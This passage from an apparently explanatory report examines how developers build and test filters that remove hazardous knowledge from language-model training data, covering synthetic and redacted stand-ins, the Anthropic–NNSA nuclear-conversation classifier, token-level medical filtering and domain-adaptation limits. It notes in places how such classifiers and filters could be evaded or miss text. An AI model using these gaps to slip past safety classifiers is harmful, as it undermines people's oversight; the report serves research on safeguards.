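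This was probably a harder test than a hazard filter would usually face. The tagger had to find the exact words that the program had replaced, while a filter judges a whole document, most of which replacement leaves unchanged. The experiment is closer to the task of a filter that has to recognise the dangerous details themselves.

Later researchers have generated entire notes. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) trained two Dutch taggers of the same design, one on 4,470 notes from Antwerp University Hospital and the other on notes written mostly by a language model. They varied the format of the generated notes and included difficult harmless text, such as medical terms named after people. The table gives the share of identifying characters that each tagger found.

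| Test notes | Trained on hospital notes | Trained on generated notes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 generated notes | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| 300 notes from the same hospital | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 notes from a general practice | 87.0% | 90.3% |

The tagger trained on generated notes did worse than the hospital-trained tagger at the hospital but better at the general practice, where the notes were unfamiliar to both. Hellemans and colleagues suggest that a model trained on real notes from one hospital also learns that hospital's habits. When they changed the format of names and dates in the test notes, the hospital-trained tagger lost up to 19.2 percentage points of recall, while the other lost at most 4.6. But the tagger trained on generated notes also removed 1.22% of the harmless text at the general practice, compared with 0.29% for the hospital-trained tagger, so some of its higher recall may come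 from flagging more text overall. It also scored 99.8% on generated notes but 90.3% at the general practice, so the first score was a poor predictor of the second.

Taggers trained on generated notes can transfer much worse than this. Cornelius and Rinaldi (*Measuring the gap*, 2026) generated medical fragments of two or three sentences and trained separate taggers for different types of identifier. With 20,000 training fragments, the F1 for dates was 0.945 on generated text and 0.430 on i2b2, a standard set of long clinical notes. For addresses, it fell from 0.997 to 0.027. i2b2 is not fully real either, because its creators replaced the patients' identifiers by hand.

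Part of the drop may come from differences between the datasets in document length and in the definition of an address. Adding some real text helped even when it came from another field. Taggers trained on mixtures of legal documents and 20–60% generated fragments did better on unfamiliar collections than taggers trained on the legal documents alone.

Cornelius and Rinaldi also found that F1 tended to drop more when word frequencies differed more between the training and test texts (a correlation of 0.54). An agency could calculate this difference between a set of stand-ins and its restricted documents without labelling the documents, and might be able to share the result even if it could share nothing else. The correlation is too weak to predict a filter's recall, but the calculated difference could help a builder choose between two sets of stand-ins.

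Redacted documents can also mislead a builder who uses them only for testing. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* describes using GPT-4 to find signs of unstable housing in 539 medical notes. Removing identifiers from the notes lowered recall and raised precision in every comparison, probably because places and dates had been useful clues. A filter that relies on such details might likewise catch more real documents than a test on redacted ones suggests.

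### A classifier built from a list of nuclear warning signs

The best-known case of working from a summary involves conversations with a chatbot. In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's staff "red-teamed" Claude, or tried to make it reveal dangerous information. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that they did this in a top secret environment.

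After about a year, the two organisations started building a classifier to spot conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not see the classified knowledge, and it did not want to show users' conversations to the government. Anthropic describes how they worked around both restrictions:

1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
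2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and they repeated the cycle.

The indicators describe restricted knowledge, and the synthetic prompts gave both sides material they could examine together. It is less clear what data the classifier was trained on. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but Anthropic's own account mentions them only for testing.

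In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of those produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so probably only about 80 were harmless.

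Eighty prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Since harmful conversations are presumably rare, most of the conversations such a classifier flagged in real use would be harmless. Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from prompts it had already used to improve the classifier.

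Anthropic then ran the classifier on some real conversations with Claude. Some of its false alarms came when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well in practice, but acknowledges that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic prompts do not capture.

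Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the indicators and test prompts are not public and Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations. The NNSA confirmed the labels of synthetic prompts, but Anthropic decided which real conversations were harmless without access to the classified information that might have changed its judgment. Because the list of indicators had to be shareable, it presumably leaves out some of the most sensitive details. A conversation that touched on one of those details without showing any of the listed indicators could get past the filter.

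A builder could make a filter for pretraining documents the same way, by generating documents from the indicators, as others have generated examples from written rules. The agency would first have to rewrite the list to cover what a document contains instead of what a user wants, as with any rules meant for conversations. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

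### Rewriting unsafe text to keep it

Developers can also rewrite unsafe documents and train the language model on the result. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using the higher of two classifiers' scores. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote text as lessons, podcasts or parent-child conversations that explained why the subject was sensitive. The resulting dataset has about 100 billion tokens. One example turns a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a parent's explanation of racism.

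The researchers first asked for summaries that avoided explicit details, but these often left out critical information. They got better results by asking for a teacher's script that kept all the ideas and made every sentence safe on its own. An agency redacting a weapons document would prefer the summaries, because redaction is meant to remove critical information.

To see whether the rewrites helped, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixtures. They taught the models to refuse harmful requests, then trained them further on math problems, which tends to weaken refusals. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

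| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewrites of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text without replacing it made the models slightly more compliant. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering affects technical knowledge more than dispositions. The test measures whether a model complies with a request, so it is weak evidence of how the rewrites would affect hazardous knowledge. A rewrite of the bee manual that kept every idea would still teach queen breeding, even if it added many warnings.

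The rewrites could also serve as training examples for a filter, with each original labelled "remove" and its rewrite "keep". The two would cover the same subject, as a matched pair should. But nearly every "keep" example would contain a warning, so the filter might learn to pass any document that has one, including a real manual with a disclaimer on its first page.

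## Trying the method on a harmless subject

Outsiders can hardly check a filter built from redacted documents or warning signs, because the originals are kept secret. In a proxy domain such as medicine, researchers can publish everything, including what the filter removed. This teaches them about the method but doesn't give them a filter for any real hazard, since a filter that recognises medicine would let through a weapons document with no medical content.

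### Why researchers remove medicine

A proxy domain has to be a subject that small models can learn. Few researchers can afford to train large models many times, and small models know so little about dangerous subjects that filtering their training data would hardly change what they know. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford give this reason for choosing medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Even their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

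Medicine is also closely related to biology. Rathi and Radford wanted their models to know biology but not medicine, much as a hazard filter should remove the dangerous part of a science and leave the rest. They based the boundary mostly on the topics in the medical exams they planned to use as tests. Symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology counted as medicine, while public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery did not. For an experiment, the boundary only has to be clear enough to apply consistently, even if a doctor might find it odd.

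In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed Spanish from a set of children's stories in English and Spanish, and biology from Wikipedia. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) removed single topics from children's stories, then moved on to the programming language Lisp and three fields closer to the hazard: virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Both groups mainly propose ways to confine a subject to a removable part of the model, and use filtering as a comparison.

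### Labelling single tokens

The filters in earlier sections keep or remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared this with removing individual tokens. If an article about a football club spends two sentences on a player's knee operation, a token filter can remove those sentences and keep the rest. Such mixtures are common in FineWeb-Edu. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that their document classifier marked as medical, only half the tokens were medical.

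Training a token classifier requires labelled tokens, which hardly anyone has. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to obtain them. When a language model reads a token, it represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom means anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large catalogue, and to rebuild the original list from them. Because it can use only a few latents at a time, many of them each come to respond to a single theme, such as references to health. Rathi and Radford used an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, which other researchers had made for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

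They turned the latents into labels in four steps:

1. One language model wrote a short description of each latent.
2. Another picked out the medical descriptions. After Rathi and Radford dropped those that fitted their latents poorly, 600 latents remained.
3. A program labelled a token medical if at least two of the 600 responded to it very strongly, at four standard deviations above their average. A single latent was not enough, because some respond to biochemistry as well as medicine.
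4. The program extended the label to any adjacent token that activated at least one medical latent, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", for example, the label should cover the whole phrase.

Nobody had to collect medical examples to define the subject, and skipping that step would be attractive for a real hazard. But Rathi and Radford warn that an autoencoder made for a small model may lack the right latents for harder subjects.

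Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier that needs much less, on 8.2 million tokens. It consists of two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of their activations. Reading in both directions helps with a word like "virus", because the words after it may show that it means a computer virus. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each reached an F1 of 0.880 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-parameter model behind O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. The final pair, with 224 million parameters each and extra training on medical papers, reached 0.894.

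For whole documents, a probe on the same pair reached 0.941. The document labels came from Claude Sonnet 4 and the token labels from the autoencoder, so the scores don't show that documents are easier to classify than tokens.

### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the filtered text. They measured how badly each model predicted medical articles and calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing power if medical tokens had been removed, and about 1/30 if medical documents had been removed. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

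The figure of 7,000 is less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending a curve below the smallest model trained, which had 61 million parameters. In these experiments the amount of training text grew in proportion to the model, so computing power grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 times therefore puts the 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 times puts it level with one of about 22 million.

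The comparison also favours the token filter. Rathi and Radford deleted non-medical tokens from the medical test articles with the same autoencoder method that had labelled the token classifier's training data, so the test mostly covers the kind of token this classifier had learned to find.

Exams and open questions are more independent tests. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest models scored close to chance after either kind of filtering, and the token-filtered ones did somewhat worse on one of the two. Scores outside medicine hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. On common health questions from the public, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One token-filtered model, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, explained that a cold is a lack of heat. Document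 filtering did less damage on these questions.

Rathi and Radford found that classifiers with better scores make better filters. They tested this by having each classifier remove exactly 20% of the tokens and training models on the rest. They also found that filtering has to start early, because starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who improves a classifier halfway through a run has therefore already lost much of the benefit.

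### What wrong labels do to a filter

Medicine is a good subject for studying label errors because researchers can start with decent labels and add errors deliberately. Rathi and Radford flipped a share of their classifier's decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. By their formula, flipping 5% of decisions raises this to about 15%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, though each further increase had a smaller effect.

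Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern with Spanish. They left a known share of the Spanish stories in a small model's training text, and the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few got through. Roland and colleagues report that when only part of the data had labels, filtering removed knowledge far less well than their own method. Both groups were promoting alternatives that tolerate missing labels, so they had a reason to look for this weakness in filtering. But Rathi and Radford, who recommend filtering, found it too. This is probably because a model learns more from the first few pages on a subject than from the same number of later pages.

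A builder with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better for larger models, but removing more text also made the models worse in general.

*DETER*, which used the same proxy domain, shows the drawbacks of high recall. Its document classifier had an F1 of 0.78, and at the threshold with the best F1, 15% of the medical documents would have stayed in the corpus. To catch 99% of them, the researchers had to remove documents containing 20% of all tokens, and more than half of those documents weren't medical. The models' general predictions did not get worse, and they improved slightly on the kind of document that the filter keeps, perhaps because the models had seen more of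 it. However, the models became worse at predicting the right answers to biology questions. The damage from a high-recall filter falls on subjects close to its target, which for a biological hazard contain the most useful science.

Rathi and Radford then tested whether a classifier can become better than the labels it is trained on. First they labelled whole documents or sentences and gave every token the label of the text around it. Token classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse than those trained on the detailed labels. Next they trained a weak classifier on a very small language model, used it to label new data, and trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the weak one when classifying tokens, but consistently did worse when classifying documents.

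They don't establish why, but the number of labels may be part of the reason. A thousand-token document gives a token classifier a thousand labels, whose errors can partly cancel out, but gives a document classifier only one.

This matters because every label on stand-in material is a weak label. WMDP's forget papers are labelled "remove" because of their subject, generated manuals because of their prompts, and redacted reports because their originals contained more. The experiments suggest that a builder with such material should consider training a token classifier, even if the labels cover whole documents. For instance, the "remove" label on a forget paper also covers its acknowledgements, but acknowledgements are just as common in the retain papers, so a token classifier may learn that they are harmless.

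Random label flips are an imperfect model of the errors from stand-in data, which cluster in particular kinds of text. Flips spread errors evenly, so the text that gets past the filter is a small sample of all of medicine. A filter trained on scientific papers, by contrast, might miss nearly every forum post. If only forum posts explain one step of a process, that step could get through despite a low overall error rate. The weak teacher's errors were probably less random than the flips, so that experiment is the closer parallel to training on stand-ins.

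The other reason is that only the labels were weak. The documents were real medical text from the same collections as the test documents. Stand-in documents differ from the target text, and a classifier that can learn despite wrong labels may still fail to recognise a kind of text that was missing from its training data.

### Training against the removed documents

*DETER* trains a model on a filtered corpus, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it adds one reverse step, which makes the model worse at predicting a batch of the most strongly medical documents that the filter removed. The researchers then trained the finished models on medical papers to see how soon they caught up with an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, a model trained only on filtered data needed 0.10 million tokens. A model that had also gone through the reverse steps needed 2.09 million, about twenty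 times as many but still only 0.010% of the text used in pretraining.

The two studies share a subject and a model design, so their results can be compared. In *DETER*, token filtering made this kind of relearning about twice as slow as document filtering did. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that it was nearly nine times as slow. Their largest model was bigger, and the filters used different thresholds, so the studies don't contradict each other. Still, if the size of the effect varies this much within medicine, the size for another subject is hard to predict.

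*DETER* makes no claim about other subjects, bigger models or hazardous capabilities. Using a harmless subject also hides a practical problem with the method, which stores the most strongly medical documents and feeds them back to the model. A developer who did the same for a weapons subject would have to keep a collection of the most dangerous text the filter had found.

### Viral proteins and the trouble with averages

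*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studies a subject much closer to a real hazard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. They didn't need a classifier, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Their study therefore shows what filtering does when the labels are almost perfect.

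In one of their tests, a model ranks mutations by their predicted effect on a protein's function, and the researchers compare this ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. For models with 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation on 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124. On 186 non-viral sets, the average hardly changed. Broken down by virus family, the results no longer look like the moderate success that these averages suggest.

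| Virus family | Sets of measurements | Average change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral sets | 31 | −0.124 |

Retroviridae account for a fifth of the measurements but more than half of the total drop. Without them, the average change would be about −0.07. They are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues are confident of any loss, since the figure for Flaviviridae comes from three sets that differ widely. The figure for Orthomyxoviridae, the family that includes the influenza viruses, barely changed. A developer mainly worried about that family who looked only at the average would have wrongly thought the filter had worked.

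The unfiltered models predicted Retroviridae sequences much better than those of any other family, which plausibly explains the pattern, since a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. The tiny change for Orthomyxoviridae could therefore mean that the unfiltered model also predicted that family poorly, so there was little to remove. It could also mean that the filtered model predicts the family well from what it learned about other proteins, in which case filtering has failed. Distinguishing these cases requires both models' scores for the family as well as the difference between them.

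A test of medical or hazardous knowledge can mislead in the same way. Filtering might remove most of a model's knowledge of anatomy but little of its pharmacology, and its average medical score would still fall. WMDP's biology questions have six topic labels, so a builder could decide in advance which topics matter most and report the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models on each topic. With an average of about 200 questions per topic, only fairly large differences would be clear.

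Maiwald and colleagues also varied how much they removed. Removing all viral proteins and proteins similar to them, instead of only those from viruses that infect humans, took out 42 times as many sequences. In models with 650 million parameters, this increased the damage to predictions of viral sequences by a factor of only 1.6. Shilov and colleagues found something similar on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of further training when they had removed medicine, chemistry and earth science along with biology, compared with 85 million when they had removed biology alone. In both cases, most of the effect came from removing the core of the subject, though broad filters are sometimes worthwhile.

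Even this study does not directly measure the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues point out that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and that nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to that ability.

### When a result carries over

The argument from a proxy domain is that because filtering removed knowledge of medicine from these models, it would also remove knowledge of a hazardous subject from a developer's model. This follows only if the two cases are alike in several respects.

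Subjects differ in how rare they are. Medicine makes up roughly 9% of FineWeb-Edu, while other subjects are far rarer. *DETER* doesn't give medicine's share, but it can be estimated from the paper's figures. Its filter removed 20% of the tokens, about 45% of the removed documents were medical, and these were 99% of all medical documents.

| What the filter removes | Share of the training data | Source of the labels |
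|---|---|---|
| Medicine (*DETER*) | about 9% | a language model |
| Biology close to a hazard (O'Brien and colleagues, threshold 0.5) | 0.94% | WMDP and a language model |
| Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or Lisp (Roland and colleagues) | about 0.25% each | the archive or code collection each document came from |
| Proteins of viruses that infect humans (Maiwald and colleagues) | 0.11% | biological databases |

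If medicine made up only 0.1% of the corpus and *DETER*'s filter erred at the same rates, its precision would fall from 45% to less than 1%. However, a filter that misses 1% of a rare subject leaves less text behind than one that misses 1% of a common subject. Roland and colleagues found that filtering worked on their rare subjects, and that its effect grew as they scaled their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But they knew which archive each document came from, so their filter had almost no chance to make mistakes.

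The hazard also has to be as easy to separate from useful knowledge as medicine is. Rathi and Radford could remove virology and immunology entirely, but a hazard filter for biology has to remove some of the material in those fields and keep the rest. The remaining text also must not teach what the filter took out. Roland and colleagues removed every story about deadlines from a set of children's stories, yet the model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. For medicine, document filtering set the largest model back much further, to about a thirtieth of its training. The story labels were exact, but stories about deadlines have nearly everything in common with other stories. A weapons method that consists mostly of ordinary laboratory skills may be closer to the deadline stories than to medicine, because the remaining text would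 still teach those skills.

Reliable labels are the condition that stand-ins are least likely to meet. *DETER* labelled 300 documents by hand to check the language model that had labelled the rest, and reported an F1 of 0.89. For a real hazard, the same check would require experts to read dangerous text. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, which a company training the world's most capable model could not do. They note that such a gap becomes harder to find as models grow.

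Researchers also need a way to test whether the knowledge is gone. Medicine has licensing exams and thousands of questions from the public, while the publicly available tests for hazardous knowledge only approximate it. Finally, the trends have to continue in models much larger than 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford think the trends might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from documents it looks up while answering.

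Even if a subject meets all these conditions, the filter could still fail, because the medical classifiers learned from real medical text rather than substitutes. Measuring how much worse a filter performs when it learns from substitutes requires testing it on some real hazardous documents.

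## Testing whether the filter catches real hazardous text

A test on stand-ins measures how well a filter recognises other stand-ins. Predicting whether it will also recognise real hazardous text is a problem of domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on one kind of data and using it on another. Machine-learning researchers have derived an upper limit on the resulting error, but calculating that limit for a hazard filter requires real hazardous documents.

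### A limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the limit for classifiers that sort data into two classes. For a hazard filter, leaving out a small allowance for sample size, it is:

error on real text ≤ error on stand-ins + difference between the two kinds of text + error of the best single classifier for both

The first term is the share of stand-in documents that the filter labels wrongly. A builder can measure it on stand-ins set aside before training.

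The second term is based on how often two classifiers of the same type as the filter disagree with each other on the stand-ins, and how often they disagree on the real text. It is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair of such classifiers can produce. For example, if the stand-ins for queen breeding are all scientific papers, while half of the real documents are forum posts, two filters could agree on every paper and disagree on every post. The builder could not tell from a test on papers which of the two filters they had.

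Researchers approximate this term by training another classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. If this classifier mislabels a fraction *e* of a balanced set, the estimate is 1 − 2*e*. This is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it makes no mistakes.

The third term is the lowest total error that any single classifier could achieve on the two kinds of text. Finding that classifier would require labelled examples of both. The total is large when the labels follow different rules. If all bee research in the stand-in set is labelled "remove", but the developer wants to remove only research on breeding, no classifier can follow both rules.

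| Term | How to measure it | Real hazardous text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error on stand-ins | Test the filter on stand-ins left out of its training | None |
| Difference between the two | Train a classifier to tell stand-ins from real text | A sample, without labels |
| Error of the best single classifier | Train and test on labelled examples of both | A labelled sample |

The second term can be estimated without labels, unlike the third, but this helps little when hazardous text is rare. Unlabelled text is plentiful both for a spam filter, which Ben-David and colleagues use as an example, and for a hazard filter, whose builder has the whole corpus. But if one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten hazardous documents, and the estimate will mostly compare harmless text with harmless text. The limit also concerns the overall error rate, and a filter that removed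 nothing from this corpus would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. To learn anything about recall, the builder has to compare the stand-ins with a set in which, say, half of the documents are hazardous, and picking out those documents takes the same work as labelling them.

Even with such a set, the limit is usually too loose to be reassuring. Suppose a filter gets 3% of a balanced stand-in set wrong, and another classifier can tell stand-ins from real text 80% of the time. The second term is then 0.6, so the filter could be wrong on 63% of the real set, even if the third term is zero. A limit of 10% would require stand-ins so realistic that the other classifier was right at most 53.5% of the time. Even then, a filter with a 10% error on a balanced real set would miss 20% of the hazardous documents if all its errors were misses. The true limit could be higher still, because this method tends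 to underestimate the second term.

The measure is more useful for comparing sets of stand-ins. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books or electronics, then tested them on clothing reviews. For books and DVDs, the difference term alone was well above one half, far too high to predict the actual error. But classifiers trained on product types farther from clothing by this measure did have higher error. Ben-David and colleagues ignored the third term, which they expected to be small because most words of praise and complaint mean the same in any review. They also note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate this term would have little need for substitutes.

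A few real examples can still improve a classifier trained mainly on substitutes. Ben-David and colleagues calculate how much weight to give each kind of data. With figures close to those of their review experiment, substitutes stop being worth using once there are about 3,130 labelled real examples, however many substitutes are available. This threshold is higher for more complex classifiers, and theirs used only 1,600 words and word pairs. Nobody building a hazard filter is likely to have that many real examples, so substitutes should remain useful for training even when some real documents are available.

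A better training method cannot replace labelled real examples. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without them, no method can guarantee success if we know only that the stand-in and real data look alike, or only that some classifier would do well on both. This holds even if any given document would have the same label in both sets. In one of the paper's examples, the two kinds of data alternate along a line, like odd and even house numbers, and have opposite labels. The simple classifiers in the example can hardly tell the two sets apart, yet the one that is always right on the first set is wrong on almost all of the second.

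Something similar could happen to a filter for queen breeding. Suppose some guides give the wrong age for the larvae, and the builder labels them "keep" because they don't work. If the filter doesn't use ages, it can't distinguish these guides from the real ones, and it will keep those too. The theorems imply that a builder has to test a filter on real examples, or assume something about them, to know whether it works. They do not imply that filters trained on stand-ins usually fail.

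### Anthropic's experiment

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is a rare case in which the same researchers tested classifiers on stand-ins and then trained language models on the filtered text. They tried several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples with the method of Constitutional Classifiers;
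- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with written rules instead of trained on examples;
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one specialised in weapons text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better;
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that learns from single words and pairs of neighbouring words;
- a list of names, which scores a document by how densely they occur in it.

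The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a helpful-only version of the same model. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 on this test, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned everything with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried adding either the prompted classifier as a second step or the list of names alongside the fine-tuned classifier. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, and took extra documents from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number.

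The list of names made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier, which had done best in the test, made the filter worse. Models trained on text from the two-step filter did slightly better on WMDP questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. They add that the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Both suggestions are plausible. The test documents were all answers to exam questions, on either ordinary science or WMDP's subjects. A corpus also contains documents that fall between the two, such as review articles, patents and news. The test may also have been too easy for the prompted classifier, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged documents that it or its helpful-only version had written. A different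 version wrote each class, so any difference in their styles would also have helped identify the label.

Distribution shift can explain why the second step looked better than it was, but it does not fully explain the result. A two-step filter presumably removes only the documents that both classifiers flag, so it removes less than the first step alone at the same threshold. This would weaken the filter even if the second classifier were fairly accurate. O'Brien and colleagues' average score on their two WMDP tests was 29.9% when they removed every document on their blocklist and 30.5% when they had a classifier review those documents first. This small difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

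Removing too little could raise the filtered model's WMDP score to the unfiltered model's, but it can't explain why the score was slightly higher. That difference could be chance, since two models can score slightly differently even if they train on equally good data. The replacement documents could also have contributed. If the two-step filter mostly removed news about weapons, and some of the replacements were science articles, the filtered corpus would contain more of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

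The most likely explanation combines these causes: the synthetic test made the prompted classifier look reliable, the classifier then kept too many documents, and chance or the replacements accounted for the rest of the result. To test this, researchers would have to remove the same amount of text with each filter, train several models on each version, and have experts label a sample of documents from the actual corpus.

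Chen and colleagues chose to use the fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction they report. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and natural science did not drop significantly. Mathematics scores did not drop significantly at this threshold either, but they were noisier.

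A third of the margin is a modest reduction, and it is hard to tell why the rest remained. The filter may have missed relevant documents, or the models may have inferred answers from general science. Some of the remaining margin may not reflect knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, which is higher than the unfiltered model's score on the whole test. Chen and colleagues also read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

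### When one stand-in serves twice

Anthropic's experiment used WMDP questions both to produce the harmful test documents and to measure what the finished models knew. This makes the evaluation partly circular, because a filter chosen for how well it recognises answers to WMDP questions should be unusually good at lowering WMDP scores.

Suppose a model could learn 200 facts about breeding queen bees, and an examiner uses a collection of papers to write questions on 50 of them. A builder trains a filter on the same papers. The filter removes nearly all the text that teaches those 50 facts but misses the forum posts that teach the other 150. A model trained on the filtered text scores no better than chance on the exam, although it has still learned three quarters of the facts.

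Training and test data are more closely linked in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, who trained their filter on a forget corpus that includes papers on which their models' test questions were based. The same corpus supplied about 305 million tokens of text for the fine-tuning attacks, and 1,000 abstracts from which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote another set of questions.

These uses can bias the results in different directions. Training the filter on the corpus and then testing the models on questions from it is likely to make the filter look better than it is. Using the corpus for the attack may make the filter look worse, because the attacker retrains the model on papers that contain some of the answers. The filtered models' resistance to that attack is therefore stronger evidence that the filter works than their low scores before it.

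The circularity matters less for the narrower claim that filtering can remove a chosen body of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues explicitly targeted performance on WMDP, and their filter had to find related text among hundreds of millions of documents outside the forget corpus. But the low scores cannot show that the filter would catch hazardous documents that WMDP leaves out.

Developers can avoid testing a filter with questions drawn from its own training papers by splitting the sources first, using some to train the filter and others to write the benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues held out 4,888 forget papers when they trained their filter. If the benchmark linked its questions to their source papers, they could have compared the models' scores on questions from the held-out papers with their scores on questions from the training papers. A similar drop in both would have been good evidence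 that the filter had learned the subject as a whole.

### False documents that raised the scores

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives a different reason to distrust the exam. They expected a model to be harder to retrain on hazardous biology if it had already learned false information about the subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget corpus in two ways. The weakly corrupted version contained errors that non-experts were not meant to notice. The strongly corrupted version changed the text radically and referred constantly to school-level cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the last stage of training for models whose data they had already filtered.

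The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn from the fine-tuning attacks, as measured by multiple-choice questions. They had no other clear benefit and often raised the models' WMDP scores instead of lowering them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess the answers. They also think that changing each document separately failed to teach the models a consistent set of false beliefs. The rewriting may also have left some true facts in place, especially in the weaker version. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

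If the first explanation is right, a model's WMDP score can rise without the model learning any correct hazardous facts. The score could then also fall when a filter removes text that merely sounds like biology, and a builder would mistake the drop for success. To help detect this, the builder could train a control model on a corpus with the same amount of harmless biology removed at random, and see how far its score falls.

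### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar data

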